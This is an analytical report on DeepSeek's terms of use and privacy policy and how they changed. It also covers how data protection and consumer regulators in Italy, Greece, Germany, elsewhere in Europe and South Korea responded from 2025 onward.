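# DeepSeek's Terms of Use and Privacy Policy, and How Regulators Responded from 2025

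## What DeepSeek's terms and privacy policy say, and how they changed

DeepSeek is an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. It runs a chatbot of the same name on a website and in a phone app. The terms of use (用户协议 in Chinese) are the contract between the company and the chatbot's users. In the privacy policy, DeepSeek states what personal data it collects, why, where it keeps the data and who receives it. When the app became popular worldwide in January 2025, DeepSeek stored users' data on servers in China under the policy then in force. Within weeks, data protection authorities in Europe and South Korea were asking questions, and several governments had barred the app from official devices. DeepSeek has since revised both documents.

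### The company and its services

Two affiliated companies appear in the documents. Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. is the data controller for the chatbot, meaning the company that decides why and how to process personal data. It and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. jointly operate the platform for software developers, according to the May 2024 and January 2025 versions of DeepSeek's open-platform terms. Italy's data protection authority wrote to both companies.

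DeepSeek released the app on 10 January 2025 and R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering, on 20 January. By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to the encyclopedia entry *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. The stock market reacted that day. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), which mistakenly gives 27 January as R1's release date, reports that the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $589 billion in market value in one session, after DeepSeek put the cost of training its model at only $5.6 million.

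People can use DeepSeek's models in three ways, with very different consequences for privacy. The app and website send everything a user types or uploads to DeepSeek's servers. The API is a paid interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the same servers, so someone may be using DeepSeek inside another firm's product without a DeepSeek account. The open weights are model files that anyone can download and run on their own computers, in which case no data goes to DeepSeek. A licence list from the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud, *开源模型协议条款说明*, shows the weights of a later R1 release, V3.1, V3.2 and two V4 models under the MIT licence, a short permissive software licence with no privacy terms. DeepSeek's privacy policy and terms of use cover only the services it hosts, so they don't apply to a hospital that runs R1 on its own machines, for example.

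### The privacy policy of December 2024

The policy in force during the January surge was dated 5 December 2024. Under it, DeepSeek collected the account details, prompts, uploaded files and chat history that users supplied, as well as data their devices sent automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* highlighted the automatic collection of IP addresses, phone models, language settings and "keystroke patterns or rhythms". Typing patterns can help identify a person and may also give clues to passwords.

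DeepSeek also obtained data about its users from other companies, according to a clause quoted by the technology site BGR. Advertisers and measurement firms passed on what people did on other websites and apps "or in stores", including in-person purchases, along with advertising identifiers and scrambled ("hashed") email addresses and phone numbers. DeepSeek used these to match its users with their activity elsewhere. BGR observed that much of this resembles the privacy policy of any app, Chinese or not. However, a chatbot app also stores users' conversations, in which people disclose things they would not type into a shopping app.

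Xataka On, another technology site, quoted provisions that let DeepSeek share information with "certain entities within our corporate group" and with "advertising or analytics partners". DeepSeek also reserved the right to review prompts and answers for safety, and to use data to meet legal obligations.

Under the February 2025 revision, DeepSeek keeps account data, prompts and payment data for as long as the account exists, and may keep information longer for a "legitimate business interest" such as improving its services. It gives no limit in months or years. This rule explains the headline of Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*, though the headline is the worst reading of it. DeepSeek also promises "commercially reasonable" security measures, but Tom's Guide found no mention of encryption.

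### Why storage in China mattered

Most of these clauses would have attracted little notice from an American or European company. The storage clause was different, because of what the Chinese state may require of a company that keeps data in China. Critics usually cite three statutes:

- The National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work (Article 7). Intelligence agencies may request that help (Article 14).
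- Under the Cybersecurity Law, also in force since 2017, network operators must give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes (Article 28 in the numbering that applied in 2025).
- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for the same purposes (Article 35). The agencies must first complete a "strict" approval procedure.

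None of these articles requires a court order. They give agencies a power, but that isn't evidence that any agency has asked DeepSeek for chat logs. Still, DeepSeek has given users little help in judging the risk. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Christakis criticizes the company for providing no transparency about possible access by Chinese authorities.

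In its privacy policy of 14 February 2025, DeepSeek reserves the right to share data with "law enforcement agencies, public authorities, copyright holders, or other third parties" when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Many companies have a similar clause, but DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, so the authorities most likely to rely on it are Chinese.

### How the storage clause changed

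DeepSeek revised its privacy policy on 14 February 2025, about two weeks after Italy's authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* reported that DeepSeek had removed keystroke patterns from the list of data collected. They were still absent from the policy text quoted in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in December 2025. The revised policy kept storage in China but added a supplement for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. From then on, the policy had two storage clauses that did not always match.

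| Version | Clause for all users | Clause for the EEA, Switzerland and the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | Storage "in secure servers located in the People's Republic of China" | None |
| 14 February 2025 | Same wording | Servers in China; data may arrive by "direct provision" or by "a transfer that we or a third-party make" |
| 22 December 2025 | "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data" in China | Same wording as February 2025 |
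| 10 February 2026 | Same wording as December 2025 | Repeats the clause for all users, with no mention of a transfer |

The data is in China in every row, but the legal description has changed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a transfer happens when one organisation sends personal data to another outside the EU, and Chapter V sets special conditions for it. Direct collection happens when a foreign company takes the data straight from the user, and Christakis argues that Chapter V does not apply to it. In February 2025 DeepSeek's wording allowed either description. In its privacy policy of 10 February 2026, the European storage clause mentions only direct collection. That wording suits the company, but it also describes more accurately what happens when someone in Paris opens the app. A general sentence elsewhere in the policy still provides for "appropriate safeguards"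 on transfers "where required".

The first row of the table conflicts with Christakis's description of the December 2024 version as "notably silent on data storage location". That description is mistaken. On 5 February 2025, nine days before the first revision, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek acknowledged in its privacy policy that it stored data on servers in China. The marketing trade publication Digiday listed storage in China among the policy's terms in the same period, and Asia Business Daily reported that the February revision left that term unchanged. Christakis's own longer study with Raj also contradicts the article. They write that the policy that alarmed regulators within days of the app's rise had "candidly disclosed" storage in China. Christakis may have been referring to the December text's lack of a clause specifically for Europeans.

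### Legal bases, training and the opt-out

The European supplement also contains a table of legal bases. The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal bases for each use of personal data, such as the user's consent, performing a contract, or a "legitimate interest" that the user's interests do not outweigh. DeepSeek relies mainly on contract for running the chatbot. For improving its technology and training its models, it cites both legitimate interests and consent "when we ask for it", so readers cannot tell from the table which basis covers a particular prompt.

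Another row of the table covers legal obligations, including orders from courts and law enforcement agencies. Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, an obligation counts as a legal ground only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, but the table does not separate European obligations from Chinese ones. DeepSeek also claims a legitimate interest in sharing information with "regulators or other government entities", without naming a country.

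Between February 2025 and February 2026, DeepSeek expanded the list of data its privacy policy says it uses for improvement and training. The earlier version listed four kinds: prompts, messages to customer support, device and network data, and usage logs. The later version adds account data, location data and cookies. DeepSeek also added "foundation model training and optimization" to the purposes for which other companies in its group may process users' data. This makes the written permission wider, though it may only describe more fully what the group was already doing.

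Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing which user data goes into training. The policy lists everything the company collects but doesn't specify which parts are used to train models. In a separate disclosure on training methods, which Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek says it also trains on public internet content and licensed data, which "may incidentally contain personal information" despite filtering. The training data may therefore include information about people who have never used the chatbot, and a setting in the app would not help them.

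Users with an account can refuse to let DeepSeek train its models on their data. In February 2025, the only way the policy gave them to do so was to email DeepSeek's privacy address. According to Christakis, the version of 22 December 2025 gave EU users a right to opt out of "using your Personal Data for training our models". Christakis and Raj, writing at almost the same time, list training without "clear legal bases or opt-out mechanisms" among regulators' recurring concerns, which could suggest that Europeans still had no such choice.

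DeepSeek's terms of use of 27 March 2026 let users opt out of model training by switching off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone". The clause has no regional limit, so EU users can opt out too. It also appears in the UK edition, *DSeek Terms of Use* (2026), where the company trades under a shortened name. Christakis doubts that European authorities have a ready way to check whether DeepSeek honours the opt-out.

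For users who leave the setting on, DeepSeek commits in its terms to use prompts and answers only "to a minimal extent", after encrypting them and removing anything that could identify a person. But the privacy policy's row on training, which includes account and location data, does not contain these restrictions.

In February 2025 DeepSeek said that its services were not aimed at children under 14, and asked users aged 14 to 17 to read the policy with a parent or guardian. By February 2026 the clause on children no longer gave an age, although the European table still referred to users who are "14 or older but under the age of 18". Regulators had meanwhile objected that the app launched without an age check.

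### The terms of use

The terms of use have received less attention than the privacy policy, though they changed more. An early English agreement, from the chatbot's alpha test, is still on DeepSeek's website. It reads as if it was written for the Chinese market. Users had to register under their real names. DeepSeek could review their prompts by hand, and it warned them not to enter anything that would lead the chatbot to produce content opposing the principles of the Chinese constitution, "overthrowing the socialist system", damaging the honour of the state, insulting martyrs or inciting unlawful assemblies. It also told them not to use variant spellings to get round the filters.

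The English terms of March 2026 include none of those political grounds. Their list of forbidden content resembles what an American company might publish: hateful, harassing or discriminatory material, pornography (with "sexual chatbots" as an example), glorification of violence or terrorism, harm to minors, instructions for crimes, and impersonation of real people without a label such as "parody".

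The wider prohibitions still apply by law to users in mainland China, though the English terms do not mention them. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, bars both providers and users from generating content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, or that undermines national unity. DeepSeek could argue that these restrictions also bind foreign users, because its terms forbid any use that violates "laws and regulations, regulatory policies" and the contract is under Chinese law. That argument would not be strong, since the Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

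Other restrictions matter mostly to researchers and competitors. DeepSeek prohibits reverse engineering, automated copying of its content, and unauthorised attempts to "probe, scan, or test vulnerabilities", which, as written, covers much ordinary security research. It also prohibits using the service for "monopolistic and unfair competition behaviors". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025), reviewing the terms in force in January 2025, warned that this could extend to benchmarking, the routine practice of comparing models, if someone deemed it anti-competitive. The terms still contained the same wording in March 2026.

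DeepSeek reversed its position on who owns the chatbot's answers. The alpha agreement reserved DeepSeek's rights in the answers, gave it a perpetual licence over whatever users uploaded, and prohibited using the service to develop competing products. Under the 2026 terms, users keep their rights in what they enter, and DeepSeek assigns them its rights in the answers. They may use the answers for "training other models (such as model distillation)". Distillation is the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. This permission is slightly at odds with the vague clause on unfair competition, but the more specific term should normally prevail. Users who publish answers must check them and label them as AI-generated. Anyone who relies on answers for decisions about a person's credit, job, housing or medical care must have a human review them.

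The terms set no firm minimum age. DeepSeek says the service is mainly for adults and requires a guardian's consent for anyone under 18, or under the minimum age in the user's country.

DeepSeek caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, so someone on the free app can recover at most $100. Chinese law governs the contract, and either side may sue in the court with jurisdiction over Hangzhou DeepSeek's registered office. Ropes & Gray noted in January 2025 that the parties had to attempt a friendly settlement before suing; by March 2026 that step had become optional. DeepSeek acknowledges that the terms do not override consumer rights that a contract cannot waive. The choice of Chinese law also does not remove the company's obligations under the GDPR, which applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU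 (Article 3(2)).

### The terms for developers

Developers who use the API must also accept DeepSeek's open-platform terms of 20 January 2025, which mainly shift responsibility onto them. Under these terms, a developer who builds a product on the API is the controller of its customers' data. The developer must tell customers how it handles their data, and must have their consent or another legal basis for passing it to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own privacy policy does not cover these customers. For example, if a travel agency in Lisbon adds a DeepSeek-powered assistant to its website, a customer who asks it about wheelchair access sends health information to a server in China, and must read the agency's privacy policy to find that out.

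Developers may also train other models on the outputs. DeepSeek caps its liability to them at the fees they used in the past 12 months, without the $100 minimum. The UK edition, DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 29 April 2026, still permits this training but now makes developers jointly liable for losses that their customers' misconduct causes DeepSeek. It also bars them from describing themselves as a "strategic partner" of the company. Developers who break the branding rules can lose their prepaid balance.

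Neither version contains a rule on whether DeepSeek trains on data sent through the API. The general terms of use count the API among the company's services and allow DeepSeek to use inputs and outputs to improve its technology. That permission covers API traffic unless a more specific rule overrides it. But the opt-out in those terms is an account setting, and the travel agency's customer has no DeepSeek account.

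## Italy's block and the other European inquiries

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was the first in Europe to act against DeepSeek. It questioned the company and, within three days, banned it from processing Italian residents' data. Authorities in about a dozen other European countries then opened inquiries or warned the public, but none seems to have imposed a similar ban.

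### Three days in January

The Italian consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained to the Garante about DeepSeek in late January 2025, according to D'Ottavio's law-firm account, *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. On 28 January the Garante wrote to both DeepSeek companies. According to its press release, *IA* (2025), it asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, why and on what legal basis, whether they kept it on servers in China, and what they used to train the model. If they had scraped personal data from the web, they had to explain how they had informed the people concerned, including people who had never signed up. The companies had 20 days to answer.

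On 29 January 2025, the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. Apple told customers it was "currently not available in the country or area you are in", according to The Local's *AI chatbot DeepSeek vanishes from Italian app stores* (2025). Asked about the disappearance, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, said, "I cannot say whether it is due to us or not," according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint.

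In a written reply the same day, the DeepSeek companies stated that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their processing. The Garante summarised this reply in its order of 30 January, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). In the accompanying press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), it called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced a full investigation.

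### The reasoning of the order

The Garante first had to establish that the GDPR applied. Under Article 3(2)(a), this depended on whether DeepSeek was offering its service, even for free, to people in the EU. On 30 January the Garante found that Italians could no longer get the app from the app stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, but it attributed this to "large-scale malicious attacks", not to any decision about Italy. The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in Italy.

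That is probably right, but the argument is weaker than the adverb suggests. Recital 23 of the GDPR requires signs that a company means to serve people in the EU, such as the use of a local language or currency. A website that they can open is not enough. The Garante cited no such sign in the order, although it could have pointed to the app's presence in the Italian stores until the day before. The country's competition authority, AGCM (2025), later recorded that the web version had also been open to Italians since 2 November 2023. DeepSeek weakened its position in February by adding a European supplement to its privacy policy. It had claimed to be outside EU law, but according to Christakis, every data protection authority that considered the claim rejected it.

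The Garante then found breaches of seven articles and of the chapter on individual rights:

| GDPR provision | What it requires | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperation with the authority | The reply left the main questions unanswered |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Clear information about the processing | The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English |
| Article 6 | A legal basis for each use of data | The policy did not set out the basis for each use |
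| Chapter III | Rights such as access and erasure | Poor information made these rights harder to exercise |
| Article 32 | Security appropriate to the risk | DeepSeek stored the data in China |
| Article 27 | A representative in the EU, appointed in writing | DeepSeek had none |

The Garante drew most of this from the privacy policy, which it misdated to 5 December 2025, more than ten months after the order. The correct year is 2024. Nobody could dispute that DeepSeek lacked a representative or that the policy was in English. The Article 6 finding is weaker because it shows only that DeepSeek had not stated its legal bases, not that it had none.

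The finding on China is the least developed, with only one sentence that names no missing security measure or Chinese law. Storing data in a particular country doesn't by itself breach Article 32, so the Garante also needs to argue who could access the data there. An urgent order may not be the place for that argument, but the Garante has not published the results of the investigation that was meant to follow.

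### What the order forbids, and what stayed online

The Garante imposed a "definitive limitation" of processing under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which is in effect a ban. D'Ottavio explains that DeepSeek may not collect, process or store Italian users' data until it has clarified and fixed the problems. "Definitive" means that the limitation has no end date. The order did not close the case, since the Garante reserved further decisions until the end of its investigation. The order imposes no fine, but ignoring it can lead to criminal penalties under Italian law and to GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

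The order binds only DeepSeek. People who had already downloaded the app could keep using it, and the website remained available, as Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the offence, but it could not force providers to block the site. Italian law allows forced blocking for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy law. The association, which does not include the largest providers, said it was open to dialogue but did not block the site. The Garante told Longo's newspaper, Il Sole 24 Ore, that without such a power "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

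The chatbot apparently still worked in Italy at the end of 2025. On 10 December, AGCM officials preparing a decision on DeepSeek asked it "come stai?" ("how are you?") and recorded its reply in Italian. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling DeepSeek "effectively excluded from the Italian market". DeepSeek did withdraw its app from the stores, but it did so before the order was issued.

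The same article, of 19 March 2026, describes the ban as continuing. In August 2026 the Garante's web page for the order carried no notice of revocation, so the ban very probably still stands in late 2026. The Garante's 2023 ban on ChatGPT ended much sooner, because OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, took only weeks to make the changes the Garante wanted. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's launch, but the Court of Rome annulled that fine on 18 March 2026, in a ruling that does not affect the DeepSeek order. The court had not published its reasons when the article appeared the next day.

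### Questions, complaints and warnings elsewhere

A company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the data protection authority of the country where that office is located. This is why Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large American technology firms. DeepSeek had no EU office, so each national authority could act on its own, and many did.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked DeepSeek on 29 January 2025 how it processed Irish users' data. A year later Christakis and Raj found no public information on the outcome, and none seems to have appeared since. Croatia's authority also requested information, France's said it would question DeepSeek, and the Dutch authority announced an investigation. In Germany, eight of the state authorities began a coordinated review on 14 February, according to heise online's *Data protection authorities initiate proceedings against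 DeepSeek*. Consumer organisations filed complaints in Belgium, Portugal and Spain.

Several authorities addressed users directly. Poland's UODO called for caution while it analysed the service (*The Personal Data Protection Office recommends caution when using DeepSeek*, 2025). Lithuania's VDAI went further, urging residents not to use the app, or at least to think carefully before entering sensitive data (*The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app*, 2025). The Dutch authority warned that people who upload someone else's details may be sending them to China without that person's knowledge.

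In its 2025 warning, *DeepSeek and data protection*, Luxembourg's CNPD confused DeepSeek's downloadable model with its hosted chatbot. It described DeepSeek as a model that people can download, then objected that prompts could be recorded and transferred, which is a risk of the chatbot but not of the downloaded model. The CNPD also advised against installing the model files. This may be sensible for security reasons, but the concern about prompts does not justify it.

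The national authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which set up a task force on ChatGPT in April 2023. At its February 2025 meeting, the Board widened the task force's remit to enforcing data protection law against AI services generally. It also planned a "quick response team" for urgent cases, as Foo (2025) reported in *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says*.

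The task force helps authorities share information and align their positions, but the authorities keep the power to ban or fine. Its May 2024 report on ChatGPT contained only "preliminary views", which gave little reason to expect quick results. Christakis and Raj's survey of the first year lists the creation of the wider task force, but no finding by it on DeepSeek.

### Greece obtains a representative

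In Greece, the civil-society group Homo Digitalis asked the Hellenic Data Protection Authority on 30 January 2025 to investigate DeepSeek. A week later the authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 21 May, in Interim Ruling 18/2025, it found that the GDPR applied to Hangzhou DeepSeek and ordered the company to appoint an EU representative. DeepSeek told the authority on 28 May that it had appointed Prighter EU Rep GmbH, a firm in Vienna. The authority closed the investigation the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Greece*.

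A representative gives users and authorities an address inside the EU for requests, complaints and legal papers. The CNPD had warned that without one, Europeans would find it "difficult, if not impossible" to exercise their rights. DeepSeek remains responsible for any breach, however. A representative is also not an EU office, so the appointment did not put a single lead authority in charge of the case.

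DeepSeek appointed a representative within a week of the order, perhaps because doing so costs far less than moving its servers or changing its training practices. The appointment was still a concession, because Article 27 applies only to companies that the GDPR binds through Article 3(2), and DeepSeek had denied in January that it was one of them. The appointment came almost four months after the Italian order (Christakis and Raj say almost five).

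It is unclear how much the Greek authority left unexamined. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority had promised in its announcement, *Hellenic DPA investigation of AI application and spyware*, to examine the application's general legality under the GDPR. Christakis and Raj describe the investigation it closed in May as focused on the representative. If a wider inquiry continued, no result has come to light.

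### Berlin turns to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, the office of Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June, the office notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). It coordinated the notification with the authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen.

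The notices relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must then review the report and decide what to do. A notice is not an order, but a platform that knows of illegal content can lose its legal protection from liability if it leaves the content up. Berlin had a reasonable basis for applying this to an app, since the DSA's definition of illegal content covers information connected with an unlawful service.

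The app stayed in both German stores. Christakis writes that Apple and Google declined the request, though neither company appears to have publicly explained its decision.

Christakis had objected to the method from the start. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary, *From Transfers to Takedowns*, such notices leave private companies to judge complicated data protection disputes, and an app could end up "illegal" in one member state and acceptable in another. Christakis would use the DSA only against companies that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate, and then through a binding order under Article 9, which the recipient can challenge in court.

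That would be fairer to the platforms, but Berlin may not have had the power to do it. Article 9 regulates such orders but does not create the power to issue them. That power has to come from another EU or national law, and the GDPR's enforcement powers are directed at those who process the data, not at the app stores that distribute their apps. The Garante had faced much the same problem with Italy's internet providers.

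### Does DeepSeek "transfer" data to China?

Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, accused DeepSeek of breaching Article 46(1) of the GDPR, part of Chapter V on international data transfers. The European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, but it has made no such decision for China. Without one, a company may transfer data there only with appropriate safeguards, and only if the people concerned have enforceable rights and effective remedies. Kamp found that DeepSeek had given no "convincing evidence" of equivalent protection. She argued that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies and that users have no effective remedy against it.

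Christakis does not dispute the danger, only that this is a transfer. The GDPR does not define the word, so the Board supplied a test in EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). All three of its criteria must hold, as set out in SCL's *EDPB consults on guidelines in Article 3 and Chapter V* (2021), a report on the draft:

1. The exporter is a controller or a processor (which handles data on a controller's behalf), and the GDPR applies to it for that processing.
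2. The exporter sends the data, or makes it available, to an importer, which is another controller or processor.
3. The importer is outside the EU.

A private person in Berlin who types a question into DeepSeek sends the data directly to Hangzhou DeepSeek. That person is neither a controller nor a processor, so there is no exporter. Christakis notes that the Board describes this situation in the first example in its guidelines and concludes that Chapter V "does not apply".

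This seems to settle the question for an ordinary user's prompts, at least under the guidelines. But data can also reach China through businesses. If an accountant pastes clients' records into the chatbot at work, the accounting firm is a controller sending data to another controller in China. That meets all three criteria, though the firm, as the exporter, would be responsible for the transfer. The same applies to a European business that passes its customers' questions to DeepSeek through the API.

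Berlin's argument could still hold if DeepSeek passes the data on to another company. A company bound by the GDPR through Article 3(2) must follow Chapter V when it transfers data, according to a briefing on the draft guidelines published by JD Supra. If Hangzhou DeepSeek passes prompts to a separate processor in China, that is a transfer even though the data is already there. Berlin referred to "Chinese data processors", and two companies could fit that description. AGCM describes Beijing DeepSeek, a subsidiary of the Hangzhou company, as the app's technical supplier, and South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to an outside cloud company in Beijing.

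But Berlin named no processor in its announcement and treated the whole flow to China as one unlawful transfer, without separating this step from the collection of data from users. Christakis is therefore right about the main flow, but Berlin may be right about a part of it that it did not specify. The wording of DeepSeek's policy at the time allowed either reading. The guidelines also don't bind the courts, which could read "transfer" more broadly.

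Even if there is no transfer, DeepSeek must still have a legal basis, inform users, respect their rights, keep data secure and have a representative. Christakis considers the Garante's reliance on the security duty in Article 32 more precise than Berlin's approach. Article 32 is probably the safer ground, but nobody has developed the argument much yet, and the Italian order gives it only one sentence. An authority using Article 32 would still have to address Kamp's concerns about state access and missing remedies. Those concerns are also why the Board applies transfer rules to companies already bound by the GDPR, as Byrne Wallace Shields' *What is a personal data transfer* explains.

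### Italy's competition authority settles

While the Garante's ban remained in force, AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority, negotiated with DeepSeek over how it should serve Italian users. AGCM objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about "hallucinations", false or invented statements in a chatbot's answers. The only warning in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. AGCM tried to notify the company on 2 April 2025, got no response, and published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June.

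This time DeepSeek hired lawyers in Milan, attended a hearing in September and offered a set of commitments in its *Formulario impegni* (2025). It promised to place a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box, repeat it on the registration page, and add a separate one to answers on medical, legal or financial matters. It would also translate its terms of use into Italian and show that version to anyone with an Italian IP address. Finally, it promised to train staff in Italian consumer law and to work on reducing hallucinations, which it said no company could eliminate.

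AGCM accepted DeepSeek's commitments on 16 December 2025. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out, and they have no end date. The decision became public on 5 January 2026, as reported in Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026). In April, AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) confirmed that the authority had closed the case without finding an infringement. The authority did the same for the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI, so it had not singled out DeepSeek for being Chinese.

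Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, thought it should have handled the case. In its *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), it argued that DeepSeek works as a search engine and so falls under the DSA, and it reserved the right to act. AGCM answered that web search is an optional function that users have to switch on.

DeepSeek's commitment to translate its terms of use into Italian fits poorly with its statement in January 2025 that it had not entered the Italian market. According to AGCM, the Italian version would be the first national adaptation of DeepSeek's site anywhere in the world. The commitment covers only the terms, not the privacy policy, which the Garante had faulted for being available only in English.

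## South Korea's suspension of downloads and what DeepSeek changed

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, one day after the Italian order. DeepSeek had just told the Garante that European law did not apply to it, but it admitted to the PIPC that it had neglected Korean law. It withdrew its app from the Korean app stores while it made changes and restored it about ten weeks later.

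### From launch to suspension

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January 2025 without a local representative, so the PIPC had to send its questions by email. It asked where users' data went, on what legal basis, and whether any of it left the country, according to Christakis and Raj. On 7 February the PIPC announced the inquiry and urged people to use the service carefully. Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek* reported that the PIPC was also seeking DeepSeek's cooperation through diplomatic channels.

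DeepSeek "acknowledged that considerations for domestic privacy laws were somewhat lacking", according to a PIPC press release quoted by Fortune (2025). Christakis and Raj date this admission to 31 January, but elsewhere they give that as the date of the PIPC's letter, so early or mid-February is more likely.

Meanwhile the PIPC had found that the app was passing user data to ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. It judged that DeepSeek would need considerable time to comply with Korean law and recommended a temporary suspension. DeepSeek agreed, and the app became unavailable in Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February.

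The suspension applied only to new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website still worked, and anyone with a foreign app-store account could still download the app, according to Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*. The PIPC explained that a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined". The Garante, by contrast, had imposed a ban first and investigated afterwards.

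According to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*, Nam Seok, the head of the PIPC's investigation bureau, knew of no other country where DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service, and said that in Italy the authorities had suspended it. That overlooks the fact that DeepSeek itself withdrew the app from the Italian app stores.

### What the inspection found

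The PIPC adopted its findings on 23 April and published them the next day. Its inspectors had examined where the data went, while the Garante had worked mostly from DeepSeek's privacy policy and one short letter. This difference mattered because the policy omitted transfers that DeepSeek was making and described a form of data collection that, by DeepSeek's account, never took place.

The undisclosed transfers went to three companies in China and one in the United States. Nam accepted that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but said DeepSeek differed because it "failed to inform users or obtain permission" (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). In its revised policy of 28 April, DeepSeek disclosed the four recipients and told users they could refuse the transfer.

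Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported a PIPC estimate that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users. That number looks like DeepSeek's roughly 50,000 daily users multiplied by the about 30 days before the suspension. If so, someone who used DeepSeek every day was counted about thirty times, and the true number of people affected was much smaller.

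The most serious finding was that DeepSeek sent the full text of users' prompts, along with data about their devices and networks, to one of the Chinese recipients, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface, and that Volcano operated separately from ByteDance. The PIPC answered that neither purpose required sending the prompts.

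DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April, according to Radio Free Asia and Korea JoongAng Daily. (Asia Business Daily gives 10 March, probably by mistake.) So for almost eight weeks after the app left the stores, DeepSeek apparently kept forwarding the prompts of people who already had it. The PIPC also told DeepSeek to have the prompts already sent to Volcano destroyed.

DeepSeek trained its models on public web data and users' prompts, but the service had no setting for users to keep their prompts out of training. The privacy policy mentioned only "service provision and improvement", which the PIPC considered too vague. DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March.

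DeepSeek claimed not to collect data from children under 14, but it did not check users' ages at sign-up. It introduced an age check during the inspection. The PIPC also told it to find out whether it had already collected such data and to delete any it found.

The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English. It also lacked information that Korean law requires, such as how DeepSeek protects and destroys personal data and how to contact its privacy officer. DeepSeek submitted a Korean version to the PIPC on 28 March and published it a month later.

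DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had never collected keystroke patterns in any country. It said it had written the clause about them while still designing the service, before deciding what data to collect. If that is true, some of the most alarming headlines of January 2025 described data collection that never happened. The published accounts attribute this explanation to DeepSeek, and none mentions a technical test.

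### How a recommendation becomes an order

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, the PIPC issues "corrective recommendations" for clear violations and "improvement recommendations" where a violation is uncertain but a change is needed. The three corrective recommendations were that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for overseas transfers, destroy the prompts sent to Volcano, and publish its policy in Korean. The four improvement recommendations covered children's data, security, a domestic representative, and the PIPC's existing guidance on protecting personal data in AI services.

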